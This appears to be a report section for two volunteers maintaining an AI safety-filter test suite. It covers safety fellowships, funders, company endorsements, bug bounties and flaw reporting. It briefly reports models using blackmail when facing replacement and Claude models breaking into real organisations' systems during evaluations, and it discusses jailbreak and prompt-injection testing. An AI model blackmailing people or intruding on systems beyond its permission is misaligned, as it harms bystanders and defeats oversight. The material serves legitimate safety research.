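| Anthropic Residency | Six weeks to six months | $350,000 to $500,000 a year, adjusted for length | Senior technical people new to AI safety | 22 November 2026 |
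| Anthropic STEM and Conceptual Reasoning fellowships | Four months | $100,000 to $167,000 in total | Specialists, mostly with a PhD | 28 October 2026 |

#### OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's first safety fellows started on 14 September 2026 and will finish on 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) expects each of them to produce something substantial by then, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. They can work remotely or from a Berkeley office shared with fellows from other programmes. OpenAI did not state the stipend in its announcement, and referred applicants to the application form for details of pay.

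The fellowship would have suited one of the volunteers quite well. OpenAI listed safety evaluation as a priority and said it valued research ability over formal qualifications, and a test suite is a kind of benchmark. But the volunteer would have needed referees, and fellows cannot study some topics without internal access, such as how OpenAI's own staff monitor unreleased models.

OpenAI took applications from 6 April to 3 May and promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. It calls the programme a pilot, so there may not be a second cohort. If there is one and the calendar stays the same, the next call would come in April 2027.

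#### Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship programme began in 2025 as a six-month pilot. In its first call for applications, Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows, who would work full time but not as employees. Fellowships now last four months, and more than 200 people have taken part.

Anthropic offered earlier 2026 cohorts a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over four months. The computing budget mentioned earlier is in addition to the stipend. The rate may have changed, so applicants may want to check the current job posting.

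Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience. Anthropic says it cares more about whether they can do research. According to USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, the main technical requirement is strong Python programming. The school's notice lists five tracks for January 2027: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. The systems and reinforcement learning tracks may have little to do with safety, so the choice of track matters for applicants who want to do safety research.

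Anthropic's researchers serve as mentors and propose projects that match the company's priorities. Each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor. So the volunteers could use the fellowship to maintain their suite only if a mentor proposed a similar project.

More than 65% of the programme's fellows have published work from their fellowship, or at least 130 people if that share applies to all 200. In one study, fellows tested 16 advanced models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers used blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict over their goals. Other fellows built Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, and software that partly traces how a model reaches an answer. Outside researchers can use both tools without a fellowship.

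Anthropic also benefits. One fellow developed a way to block classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic used it in the safeguards for its more capable models. More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company full time. The programme is therefore partly a way of hiring, which is good for fellows who want a job at Anthropic but less useful for building independent organisations. Anthropic says it has also helped many fellows find full-time safety work elsewhere.

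Neither company gave the number of applicants in these announcements, so candidates can't estimate their chances as they can for the Alignment Project.

#### Better-paid places for specialists

Anthropic pays established specialists much more. Its Residency is for people such as professors and technical founders who want to move into AI safety. Anthropic gives them a mentor, a computing budget and time to study the field. At the advertised rate, a six-week placement pays roughly $40,000 to $58,000.

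Anthropic's STEM and Conceptual Reasoning fellowships are mainly for testing and improving Claude's reasoning in fields such as science, law and philosophy. NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* reports that fellows must arrange their own permission to work in the United States. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers fellows access to internal evaluation tools. Some projects may help with safety, but these fellowships are not a way to fund an outside safety tool. They pay around one and a half to two and a half times as much as the safety fellowship did earlier in 2026.

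### The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation is potentially the largest funder described here. It is a nonprofit that received 26% of OpenAI when the company reorganised in 2025, a stake worth about $130 billion by March 2026, according to Observer. The Foundation is legally separate from the company, which pays for the mental health grants and others described above. But most of the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, so it is not an independent source for a project that wants money unconnected with OpenAI's success.

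In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and for AI resilience, meaning work that helps society cope with the risks of AI. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience programme, which covers the safety of AI models, the protection of young users, and preparation for biological threats, natural or AI-assisted.

Much less money is available in the near term, though the amount is still large for this field. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a commitment of at least $1 billion over the next year for health, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes, but does not specify how much will go to resilience. In 2024 the nonprofit gave away only about $7.6 million, including $1 million to the AI safety fund at Meridian.

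There seems to be no easy way to apply. In spring 2026 the vendor blog Granted AI found no call for proposals, application portal or eligibility rules. The OpenAI Foundation has since listed AI resilience among its three main programmes. Its home page offers a mailing list that covers grant opportunities, but no application form. Interested projects can join the list and check the programme's announcements, where any call is likely to appear.

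The OpenAI Foundation has shown it can run an open call. It began accepting applications to its 2026 People-First AI Fund on 15 June, and on 1 October it announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000. But the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes grants for community services, the arts and local journalism in the United States, so an AI safety charity would not normally qualify.

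If the resilience programme opens a similar call, applicants may have only a few weeks to respond. A project could prepare now by writing a two-page proposal and a budget, and by finding a host organisation if it is not incorporated. The People-First grants are unrestricted, so recipients can spend them on whatever they need. The same terms would suit a volunteer project that mainly needs to pay people well, but the Foundation has not promised them for resilience grants.

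### How long applicants wait

| Scheme | Deadline | Result | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic STEM and Conceptual Reasoning fellowships | 28 October 2026 | Offers expected by 20 November | About three weeks |
| OpenAI mental health grants | 19 December 2025 | Promised by 15 January 2026 | Just under four weeks |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 3 May 2026 | Promised by 25 July | Twelve weeks |
| Alignment Project, first round | 10 September 2025 | Planned for 5–19 November; announced on 20 February 2026 | Eight to ten weeks planned; 23 weeks to the announcement |
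| AI Safety Fund, second round | January 2025 | Announced on 11 December 2025 | About eleven months |

The companies' own schemes look much faster than the two shared funds, but the comparison is a little unfair because the companies' dates are promises, while some of the shared funds' dates are those of public announcements, which may have come well after applicants heard. Still, a fund with many backers can be expected to take longer, as it has more people to consult and more contracts to sign.

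The wait matters most to projects with no reserves. Suppose the volunteers had found a university to host them and won an Alignment Project grant. If they had heard only on the day of the announcement, they would have waited 23 weeks from the deadline. Signing the agreement and starting work could take another month, and the first payment would come at least a month after that, so they would have gone about seven months without any grant money.

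A project that needs to pay someone sooner would do better to look outside AI companies. BlueDot Impact's rapid grants are small, but they go to this kind of project. Either volunteer could also apply now for a later cohort of the Anthropic Fellows Program, but they would have to set the suite aside for four months, since the first call specified 40 hours a week.

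## Company endorsement of outside safety tools

No large AI company seems to run a public process where outside developers can submit a safety tool for accuracy testing and get an endorsement if it passes. A project can get several other things from a company that look like endorsement on a website, but most show only that the company approved an applicant or signed up a customer. The best evidence that a tool works is that a company relies on it for its own tests or products.

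| Act | Who decides | What they usually check | How a project gets it | Evidence that the tool works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit award | Staff of the credit programme | The applicant and the planned work | Apply | Very little |
| Programme badge | Staff of the programme | Eligibility | Join | None |
| Marketplace listing | The marketplace's operator | The seller, and often known security flaws | Register and submit the product | Very little |
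| Logo on a partner page | Partnership or marketing staff | The relationship | Sign an agreement, or sometimes just ask | Very little |
| Joint release | Both partners | Whatever they agree to test | Work with the company, often for months | Some, though often about the company's own tool |
| Use in a model report | Staff who test the model | Whether the tool measures something they need to know | Publish a tool that others can easily run | Fairly good, for the use described |
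| Adoption in the company's products | Engineering and safety teams | Accuracy, speed, cost and security | Solve a problem the company has | The best of the seven |

### Badges, listings and logos

Anthropic does not require a test of whether a tool works before it awards research credits or gives maintainers free subscriptions. An award shows at most that someone at Anthropic thought the plan was worthwhile.

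Badges are an even weaker endorsement. Members of NVIDIA's Inception programme can display one, but a startup with a useless filter could meet all the entry conditions given earlier.

Marketplaces do some technical checks. AWS scans submitted software for known vulnerabilities. It also offers its partners a Foundational Technical Review, which covers security, reliability and operations, and software that passes can carry a badge. This may be the closest a large cloud provider comes to formal endorsement. The review would help a buyer who worries that a safety filter will leak data, but it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the filter catches.

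Logos on partner pages are hard to interpret because a "partner" can be a funder, a customer, a reseller or a co-developer. Readers can usually find out which from the partnership announcement.

### Outside tests in model reports

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, reporting its abilities and the results of safety tests. Some of these tests come from outside the company. For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI used an adapted version of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test by academic researchers. The test added known jailbreaks to harmful requests and checked whether the model still refused. OpenAI graded the answers with its own software, so its use of StrongREJECT is better evidence for the attacks than for the original scoring method.

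Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan developed with AISI. The benchmark measures how often attackers can redirect an AI agent by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page (prompt injection). Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the model.

There is no application form for this kind of recognition, but the volunteers could improve their chances by publishing a short paper with the suite, numbering its versions, and including results for several well-known filters. Being named in a system card would be good evidence that specialists found the suite useful, but weaker evidence that it is the best test of its kind, since companies choose which results to publish and may favour tests on which their models do well.

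### ROOST

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is the clearest case of AI companies publicly endorsing and funding shared safety tools. It is a nonprofit that provides free software for finding, reviewing and removing harmful content online. ROOST launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 with more than $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). Its president, Camille François, gave the figure as $28 million in *Launching ROOST*.

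The corporate founding partners were Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. Philanthropic funders also joined, including the Knight and McGovern foundations and organisations linked to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. François did not break the total down by donor, so it is unclear how much came from AI companies.

Discord had a practical reason to take part in ROOST. It had used Smyte, which scanned content for abuse, until Twitter bought the company in 2018 and cut off its customers within half an hour of announcing the deal. Discord then had to build its own tools. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) recounts this history and reports that ROOST's partners agreed to use its tools and contribute code, which is a more useful commitment than only publicly endorsing the project. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among the partners.

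#### Who controls ROOST

François describes ROOST as "not a corporate membership organization". Its first board, announced in December 2025, had seven directors. In *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*, François describes only one of them, Vincent Courson of Google, as working for a corporate founding partner. ROOST has since added three more directors, including the journalist Maria Ressa.

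Companies have more influence on the Technical Design Committee, which the board appoints to guide development of ROOST's software. Shen's *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee* listed eight members, including staff from OpenAI, Roblox, Bluesky and GitHub. One of the two chairs runs safety engineering at Roblox, and the other is ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, who used to lead Anthropic's safeguards team. Members serve for 18 months.

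ROOST also appoints each project's initial maintainers, who decide what code to accept. Under ROOST's *Project Roles*, maintainers are normally individuals, so a company does not become a maintainer when one of its engineers does. ROOST has final control of the repositories where it hosts the code, but the licences let anyone copy the code and develop it separately, which limits how far ROOST or its funders could push a project in a direction its users dislike.

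#### gpt-oss-safeguard

The best-known joint release is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model for classifying harmful content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented it on 29 October 2025 as a research preview in two sizes. The model reads a written policy that the developer supplies, applies it to a message or a whole chat, and gives its reasoning. Most older classifiers instead learn fixed rules during training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a forum for nurses could allow discussion of drug doses that a children's app would block, and either could change its rules without retraining the model.

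OpenAI developed the model with Discord, ROOST and the company SafetyKit, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. ROOST helped write the user guide and tested the model. In ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, Rao called it "skillful at understanding different policies", but the announcement contains no test scores.

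Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the model beat GPT-5 on tests with several policies at once. But OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on large sets of examples still do better on complex tasks, so a platform with many labelled examples of one kind of abuse may be better off training its own classifier.

In this release, ROOST mostly vouched for OpenAI's model. OpenAI showed that it trusted ROOST's staff to test and explain the model, but did not evaluate ROOST's own software. ROOST had a reason to be positive, since OpenAI was one of its founding partners. The Apache 2.0 licence lets users keep and modify the copies they have downloaded, even if OpenAI stops supporting the model.

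OpenAI came closer to endorsing an outside tool on 16 November 2026, when it launched a classifier for finding previously unknown child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI connected the classifier at launch to Coop, ROOST's software for reviewing content. Organisations can apply to use the classifier for free, but they need a way to review flagged material and report it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Coop lets them do both. The choice of Coop suggests that OpenAI thought it could handle very sensitive material.

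#### What ROOST has shipped

ROOST's two main tools both started outside the organisation. Discord built and donated Osprey, which applies a platform's rules to user activity as it happens and helps staff investigate patterns of abuse. Coop was a commercial product called Cove until ROOST acquired the technology in July 2025. The team spent several months rebuilding it so that organisations could run it themselves, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). The first version came out in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June.

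Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* warned that platforms might find ROOST's tools hard to fit into existing systems. This was partly right, as ROOST acknowledged in its May 2026 roadmap that Coop was difficult to install. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* announced simpler installation and rewritten documentation. In May, ROOST still had not hired any full-time engineers for its development team, so users depended heavily on contributors.

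Both tools are in use. The social network Bluesky runs Osprey, which by ROOST's count processes more than 50 million events a day at organisations like Bluesky, though Shen had earlier written of hundreds of millions. Kyodo, a small messaging platform, pays $260 a month to run Coop. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) puts this at 60% less than the alternatives, which implies that they cost about $650 a month. In its first two weeks with Coop, Kyodo caught 19 threats to child safety that it would otherwise have missed.

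These are ROOST's own success stories, and a count of threats caught leaves out those that got through. But they are better evidence than a badge or a logo, because the platforms rely on the tools every day and could stop using them.

#### The ROOST Model Community

Alongside gpt-oss-safeguard, ROOST started a community for people who build or use open safety models. It provides office hours, examples of written policies, and an online space for comparing models on performance and cost. It has since added models from Mistral, Roblox, Zentropi, Musubi and the Canadian research institute Mila.

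Membership in the ROOST Model Community does not certify a model's accuracy. When Mistral's Shieldstral joined in August 2026, Ponak cited Mistral's own benchmark scores in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* and reported that ROOST had found the model worked better with detailed policies than with short ones. Roblox's voice classifier finds 61% of violations when set to flag no more than 1% of harmless speech, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* (2026). At that setting, it would miss 39 of every 100 violations, which might be acceptable for an early warning but not for a platform's only protection.

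Models that take a custom policy are also hard to test. Ponak explains that a model can score well because its built-in judgment happens to match the policy in the test, then fail when a customer's rules differ. He says work on shared evaluation methods is still at an early stage.

ROOST's leaders have been frank about how little is known in child safety. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argued in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that developers of child-safety models rarely document how well the models work or where they fail. On 10 November ROOST announced a study of how accurately existing tools detect CSAM. Rebecca Portnoff, a member of the Technical Design Committee, leads the study, which should also produce a guide to evaluating such tools.

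#### How to join

Anyone can report a problem with ROOST's projects or propose a code change, which a maintainer must approve. Regular contributors may become maintainers. The Model Community is open to all, and ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026) invites companies, research institutes and independent builders of open safeguards to get in touch.

Developers can also donate a whole tool to ROOST. *Releasing and consuming open source*, by Bertucio de Hollembeak, advises both developers who want to do this and those who would rather publish independently. ROOST provides code hosting, industry contacts, expert advice and some engineering help. In return, the developers give up final control of the repository, though they could still leave with a copy of the code.

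ROOST is not building new detection models, age verification or tools for a platform's end users. The volunteers' test suite falls outside its main products, but could help with the evaluation problem that Ponak describes. The volunteers could write policies that differ from what most models would decide by default, such as one that allows detailed discussion of drug doses, and test whether each model follows them. ROOST's roadmap includes evaluation datasets and benchmarking for Coop in 2027.

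The volunteers could start by presenting a few results at the community's office hours. They could also propose the suite for ROOST's public directory of open-source safety tools. A listing would help people find the suite, but the volunteers shouldn't describe it as an endorsement.

### Coalitions and hosting foundations

Industry bodies are another way to work with several companies at once. Membership shows that an organisation takes part, and perhaps that it has paid a fee.

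| Body | What it does | How outsiders take part | What participation certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Writes guidance and shares tools for securing AI systems | Sponsor it, or contribute to its technical work | Nothing about a participant's products |
| MLCommons | Develops shared tests for AI systems | Join a working group, or submit a system for testing | Nothing; a published grade applies to the system tested |
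| Linux Foundation | Hosts open-source projects | Propose a project to the relevant part of the foundation | Open licensing and shared governance, but not accuracy |

The Coalition for Secure AI started in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards body. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI were among its founding sponsors. Individuals can contribute without paying for sponsorship, so the volunteers could propose text on how to test filters. If the coalition adopted their method in its guidance, that would be much more worth mentioning in an application than membership.

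MLCommons comes closer to certifying safety. Its AILuminate benchmark tests a chat system with prompts from 12 categories of hazard and grades the answers on a five-step scale from poor to excellent. MLCommons keeps some prompts secret so developers can't train on them. The grade applies to a chat system, so a filter's developer could not claim it just because a highly graded system uses the filter. The volunteers are more likely to be useful as contributors, for example by offering test prompts on a hazard the benchmark covers poorly.

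The Linux Foundation, which also distributes some of the companies' grants for open-source security, can serve as a neutral host for a project. Its AI branch admits projects at different stages of maturity, based on criteria such as governance and the number of active contributors. The foundation usually takes ownership of the project's name so no single company controls it. IBM moved its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to the foundation in 2020. The extra administration would probably not be worth it yet for two volunteers with few users.

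Small projects can get a more modest credential, the free Best Practices Badge, from the Open Source Security Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. The badge covers matters such as how a project handles vulnerability reports. Projects mostly assess themselves, so the badge is a sign of good habits but doesn't show that a project's filter works.

A project can also seek recognition from outside the industry. The Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry on 9 November 2026, after checking it against a public standard for open licensing, documentation, privacy and protection from harm. The process is more formal than anything an AI company seems to offer for safety tools, and any open-source project can apply. But the standard does not measure how accurately a tool detects harmful content either.

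### What recipients may claim

Before putting a company's name on its website, a project that has received support must consider the terms of the award, the company's trademark guidelines and the law.

Award terms on publicity differ widely. AWS and Thinking Machines Lab require approval for some public statements, while the page for Anthropic's safety credits has no rule on publicity. Anthropic may name the open-source maintainers it supports, but this does not give the maintainers the right to use Anthropic's logo.

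Trademark guidelines usually let people name a company's product to describe how they use it, but tend to require permission for logos and prohibit names that make an outside product look like the company's own. The volunteers could write that their suite works with Claude, but calling it "Claude Safety Check" would risk a complaint. OpenAI's brand guidelines have discouraged developers from describing ordinary use of its API as a partnership.

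In the United States, a company can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, over commercial statements that are likely to confuse people about whether it sponsors or approves a product, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising. European Union law bans traders from telling consumers that a public or private body has endorsed a product when it has not. Some of these rules may not apply to an unpaid hobby project, but the volunteers would be unwise to rely on that, especially if they later sell support for the suite.

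Suppose Anthropic gives the volunteers $1,000 in API credits, and they consider three sentences for their website:

1. "Anthropic gave us $1,000 in API credits, which we used to run these tests; it has not reviewed or endorsed the results."
2. "Our work is supported by Anthropic."
3. "Anthropic trusts our test suite to keep AI safe."

The first sentence is accurate if the volunteers did use the credits that way. Readers learn the size and form of the award and can judge whether it matters. If the credits came from AWS, the volunteers would need the company's consent before publishing even that sentence.

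The second sentence is true but vague, and some readers will assume that Anthropic pays the volunteers or that its staff have checked the suite. It would be fairly harmless in the acknowledgments of a paper that gives the details elsewhere, but it could easily mislead in large type on the home page, next to Anthropic's logo. Adding "with $1,000 in API credits" would fix most of the problem, and the volunteers should change "is" to "was" once the credits run out.

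The third sentence is misleading. The award doesn't show that Anthropic has tested the suite or relies on it. A startup might choose a filter because it scored well on a suite that Anthropic supposedly trusts, and then fail to catch requests that the suite never covered. A disclaimer at the bottom of the page would not fix this, since many readers would never see it. The volunteers could write something similar only if Anthropic had adopted the suite and agreed to the wording.

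Projects that receive credits from Anthropic should also disclose them whenever they publish results about its models. Under the FTC's guidance, people who promote a product should disclose free goods or payments that could affect how much readers trust their endorsement. A table of test results may not count as promotion, but if a Claude-based filter ranks first, readers will want to know who paid for the tests.

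## Working with company safety teams

Anyone can tell an AI company about a flaw in one of its models. Outsiders who want more access than ordinary customers get have to apply, know someone on the staff or wait for an invitation, and they usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

| Route | Entry requirement | What the outsider sees | Confidentiality | Payment | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
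| Flaw report | None | The public product | Usually a delay while the company fixes the flaw | None | Yes, after the delay |
| Public bug bounty | Registration with the bounty platform | The public product | The programme's rules | Up to $7,500 at OpenAI | Under the programme's rules |
| Private bug bounty | A successful application | The company's test questions and sometimes a free model to attack | NDA | Up to $35,000 at Anthropic and $50,000 at OpenAI | At Anthropic, only with its consent |
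| Red-teaming network | Expertise the company wants | Often unreleased models | Usually an NDA | Usually paid by the project | Depends on the NDA |
| Work with an employee | An existing collaboration | What the project needs | By agreement | None stated | By agreement |
| Testing before release | Selection by the company | Nonpublic models, sometimes internal records | Contract | Depends on the contract | Negotiated |

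### Reporting a flaw

A small project can reach a safety team most easily by reporting a flaw, but the right address is often hard to find. Anthropic takes security vulnerabilities through a web form and asks for safety problems and jailbreaks by email, but its security bounty rules list a different email address for jailbreaks. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour from one of its vulnerability policies and directs people who report them to "dedicated channels".

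*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. It found that many AI researchers did not know OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields.

Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it (a website, the API or another company's product) and the reporter's location, which can affect which laws apply. Most forms either have a field for the model's name only or leave a blank box for the rest. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw, since that affects how quickly they must act, but only two of the forms include this question.

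So the two volunteers should put these details at the top of any report, even if the form doesn't ask for them. If their suite shows that a company's filter misses a whole category of threats, they could add ten failing examples and how often each failed in repeated runs. The safety team can then reproduce the problem without installing the suite.

Reporters should not attach sexual material involving children to an ordinary flaw report, because possessing or sending it can be a crime, even as evidence. They should instead contact the authority that handles it in their country. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on this.

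### Bug bounties

AI companies mostly pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in their products and universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. They rarely pay for evidence that a model sometimes gives a bad answer.

| | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI Bio Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | 25 March 2026 | 16 March 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
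| What earns a reward | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge |
| Maximum reward | $7,500 | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Entry | Public, through Bugcrowd | Application, then an invitation through HackerOne | Application stating affiliation and experience; a ChatGPT account |
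| NDA | None stated | Yes | Yes |

Bugcrowd and HackerOne run bounties on behalf of many companies.

#### OpenAI's public programme

OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty. It accepts prompt injection against its agents only if the attack works at least half the time. It may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A finding that a model answers 3% of harmful requests would therefore probably earn nothing, even though that rate could do a lot of damage across a very large number of requests.

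To get the full $7,500, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to fix it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI decides the amount. DIGIT reported that the programme paid two rewards in its first few days, averaging $500. Two payments are weak evidence about later ones, but rewards in OpenAI's much larger security bounty programme had recently averaged about $591, so a few hundred dollars is a more realistic expectation than the maximum.

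#### The private programmes

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and free use of a version of Anthropic's latest model, with the same safeguards customers face. Participants may use the model only for authorised attacks. Anthropic alone judges whether a jailbreak is new and reveals enough to earn a reward, and it pays more for jailbreaks that produce more detailed and accurate answers.

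Under the NDA, participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not publish any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed, or describe the questions, the safeguards or the models they tested. Anthropic can keep, share and publish everything they submit. A doctoral student could spend months on this work and have nothing to put in a thesis, so anyone who needs a paper should ask what they may publish before they start.

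Rewards have risen quickly. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 when it first paid for attacks on unreleased safeguards, and paid up to $25,000 in a later round for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI (2026) raised its top biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. Since the end of that month, the programme has covered only GPT-5.6, though OpenAI plans to add later models.

Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme for reporting jailbreaks that unlock dangerous cybersecurity abilities in Claude Fable 5, a model it first released in June 2026. It did not state a reward in the announcement.

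#### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, and its bounty for AI products covers three of them. Longpre and colleagues found that Google sends reports of content that breaks its rules to other channels. A harmful answer alone is therefore unlikely to earn money. Microsoft has paid for security flaws in its Copilot assistants, and SecurityWeek reports that the company has extended its bounties to third-party code. Meta also runs a bug bounty focused on security and privacy. Companies often add and remove products, so it helps to check each programme's current scope before testing.

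The volunteers' suite is a poor match for all of these programmes because it measures how often ordinary harmful requests get past a filter, while bounty hunters look for one technique that works nearly every time.

### Permission to break the usage policy

Anthropic offers only two routes for research that would breach its usage policy: an internal approval process, which an Anthropic employee collaborating on the research can start, and the Model Safety Bug Bounty. If Anthropic approves the employee's request, it labels the researcher's account, presumably so that enforcement staff can recognise the work.

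These routes leave out much safety research. The bounty permits attacks aimed at biological questions, so it would not cover a study of whether Claude helps people write threats or scams. A researcher would need an Anthropic employee willing to help with that study, and the company does not offer a way to find one.

A rule like this favours people who already know the company. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes. The evidence came from informal conversations, so the impression may have been wrong. Anthropic's own rules, however, make a personal connection a condition of the exemption.

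The volunteers could try to build such a connection honestly, for example by repeating a published test by Anthropic's staff, finding a problem with the scoring, and sending the staff a page of results obtained without forbidden prompts. A specific result about someone's own work is more likely to start a collaboration than a general request for help. Building the connection will still take time, and the volunteers should not schedule work that depends on the exemption until they have it in writing.

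### Red-teaming networks

A red-teaming network is a pool of outside experts a company can call on to attack its models. OpenAI invited people to join one in September 2023. It wanted specialists in fields such as law, medicine and languages as well as computing, and said some might work only five to ten hours a year. OpenAI paid for work on red-teaming projects but warned that they often came with non-disclosure agreements. Members would be free to publish their other research.

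That call closed in December 2023, but anyone interested could ask OpenAI whether it is taking new members. Companies also recruit testers directly or through contractors. Gray Swan, the security company whose tests Anthropic has used, has run contests in which members of the public attack models from several developers for prizes. A contest may be the better choice for someone with skill but no credentials or contacts.

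A network is better suited to individuals than to projects. If one of the volunteers joined, the company would choose the model and the question, and it might not let the volunteer use the results in the suite.

### Testing before release

Before releasing a model, companies may let a few outside organisations test it under contract. There is no standard contract, so one evaluator may get a few days with a nearly finished model while another works inside the company, as METR does under the embedded-evaluator pledges. Governments also get access. In 2026, Anthropic said it was expanding its pre-release testing with the US government.

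A contract's publication terms can matter more than the access it grants, because an evaluator who finds a serious problem but can't publish it helps only the company. Project Glasswing's partners, who used the nonpublic Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws, at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting them share findings, tools and code with people outside it, including regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they disclosed flaws responsibly, according to Quartz (2026).

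Before signing a testing agreement, a small organisation should know which version of the model it will test, for how long, and whether the company can change that version midway. The contract should set a deadline for the company's review of a draft and state the grounds on which the company can remove text. It should also cover payment if testing stops early, though some evaluators limit the money they accept from companies.

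#### How companies withdraw access

In July 2026 Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations after incidents during testing. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It later resumed the external evaluations.

The halt was reasonable, since further tests might have harmed more bystanders. But evaluators who had nothing to do with the incidents presumably had to stop too. If one of them had promised a funder results by August, it could have missed the deadline.

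Even models on general sale can become unavailable. Anthropic says it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic has since redeployed the model worldwide, but a project partway through studying it in June would have had to wait or start again with another model.

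Projects can reduce the damage by also running every test on a public or open-weight model and promising funders only the results from those models. A comparison with the nonpublic model is then useful but not essential to the project.

### Flaws that affect several companies

A technique that gets past one company's safeguards may also work on other companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect their models too, so whoever finds the technique usually has to report it to each company.

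The volunteers would write one core report and adapt it to each form. They should tell each company who else has received it and propose the same publication date to all of them. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days before publishing. The volunteers can also send the report to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which accepts reports about any company's systems and has long coordinated fixes between software firms.

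The volunteers should read another company's usage policy before testing whether its model has the same flaw, since the test might violate that policy. If they can't get permission to run the test, they can tell the company they suspect its model has the flaw.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, to remove some of this work. A reporter answers as few as six required questions and can then choose which developers, security agencies and incident databases to send the report to. The tool doesn't store reports by default, and reporters can also download a report and send it themselves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, and several organisations have agreed to receive reports through the tool. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, so anyone reporting a serious flaw may want to confirm that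 each company has received the report.

An NDA can prevent a researcher from warning other companies about a flaw. If a participant in Anthropic's private bounty finds a universal jailbreak that seems likely to work on rival models, the NDA bars them from disclosing it outside the programme, including to Google or OpenAI, without Anthropic's consent. This is in tension with Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which encourages security researchers to work with other AI organisations. The participant should ask for consent in the original report, and anyone who finds such a flaw before joining a private bounty may want to notify the other companies first.

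#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in 2025 to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Outside projects are not part of that agreement and have no right to see what the members exchange. A project could ask a member company to pass a report on to the others, but should not assume that the company has done so.

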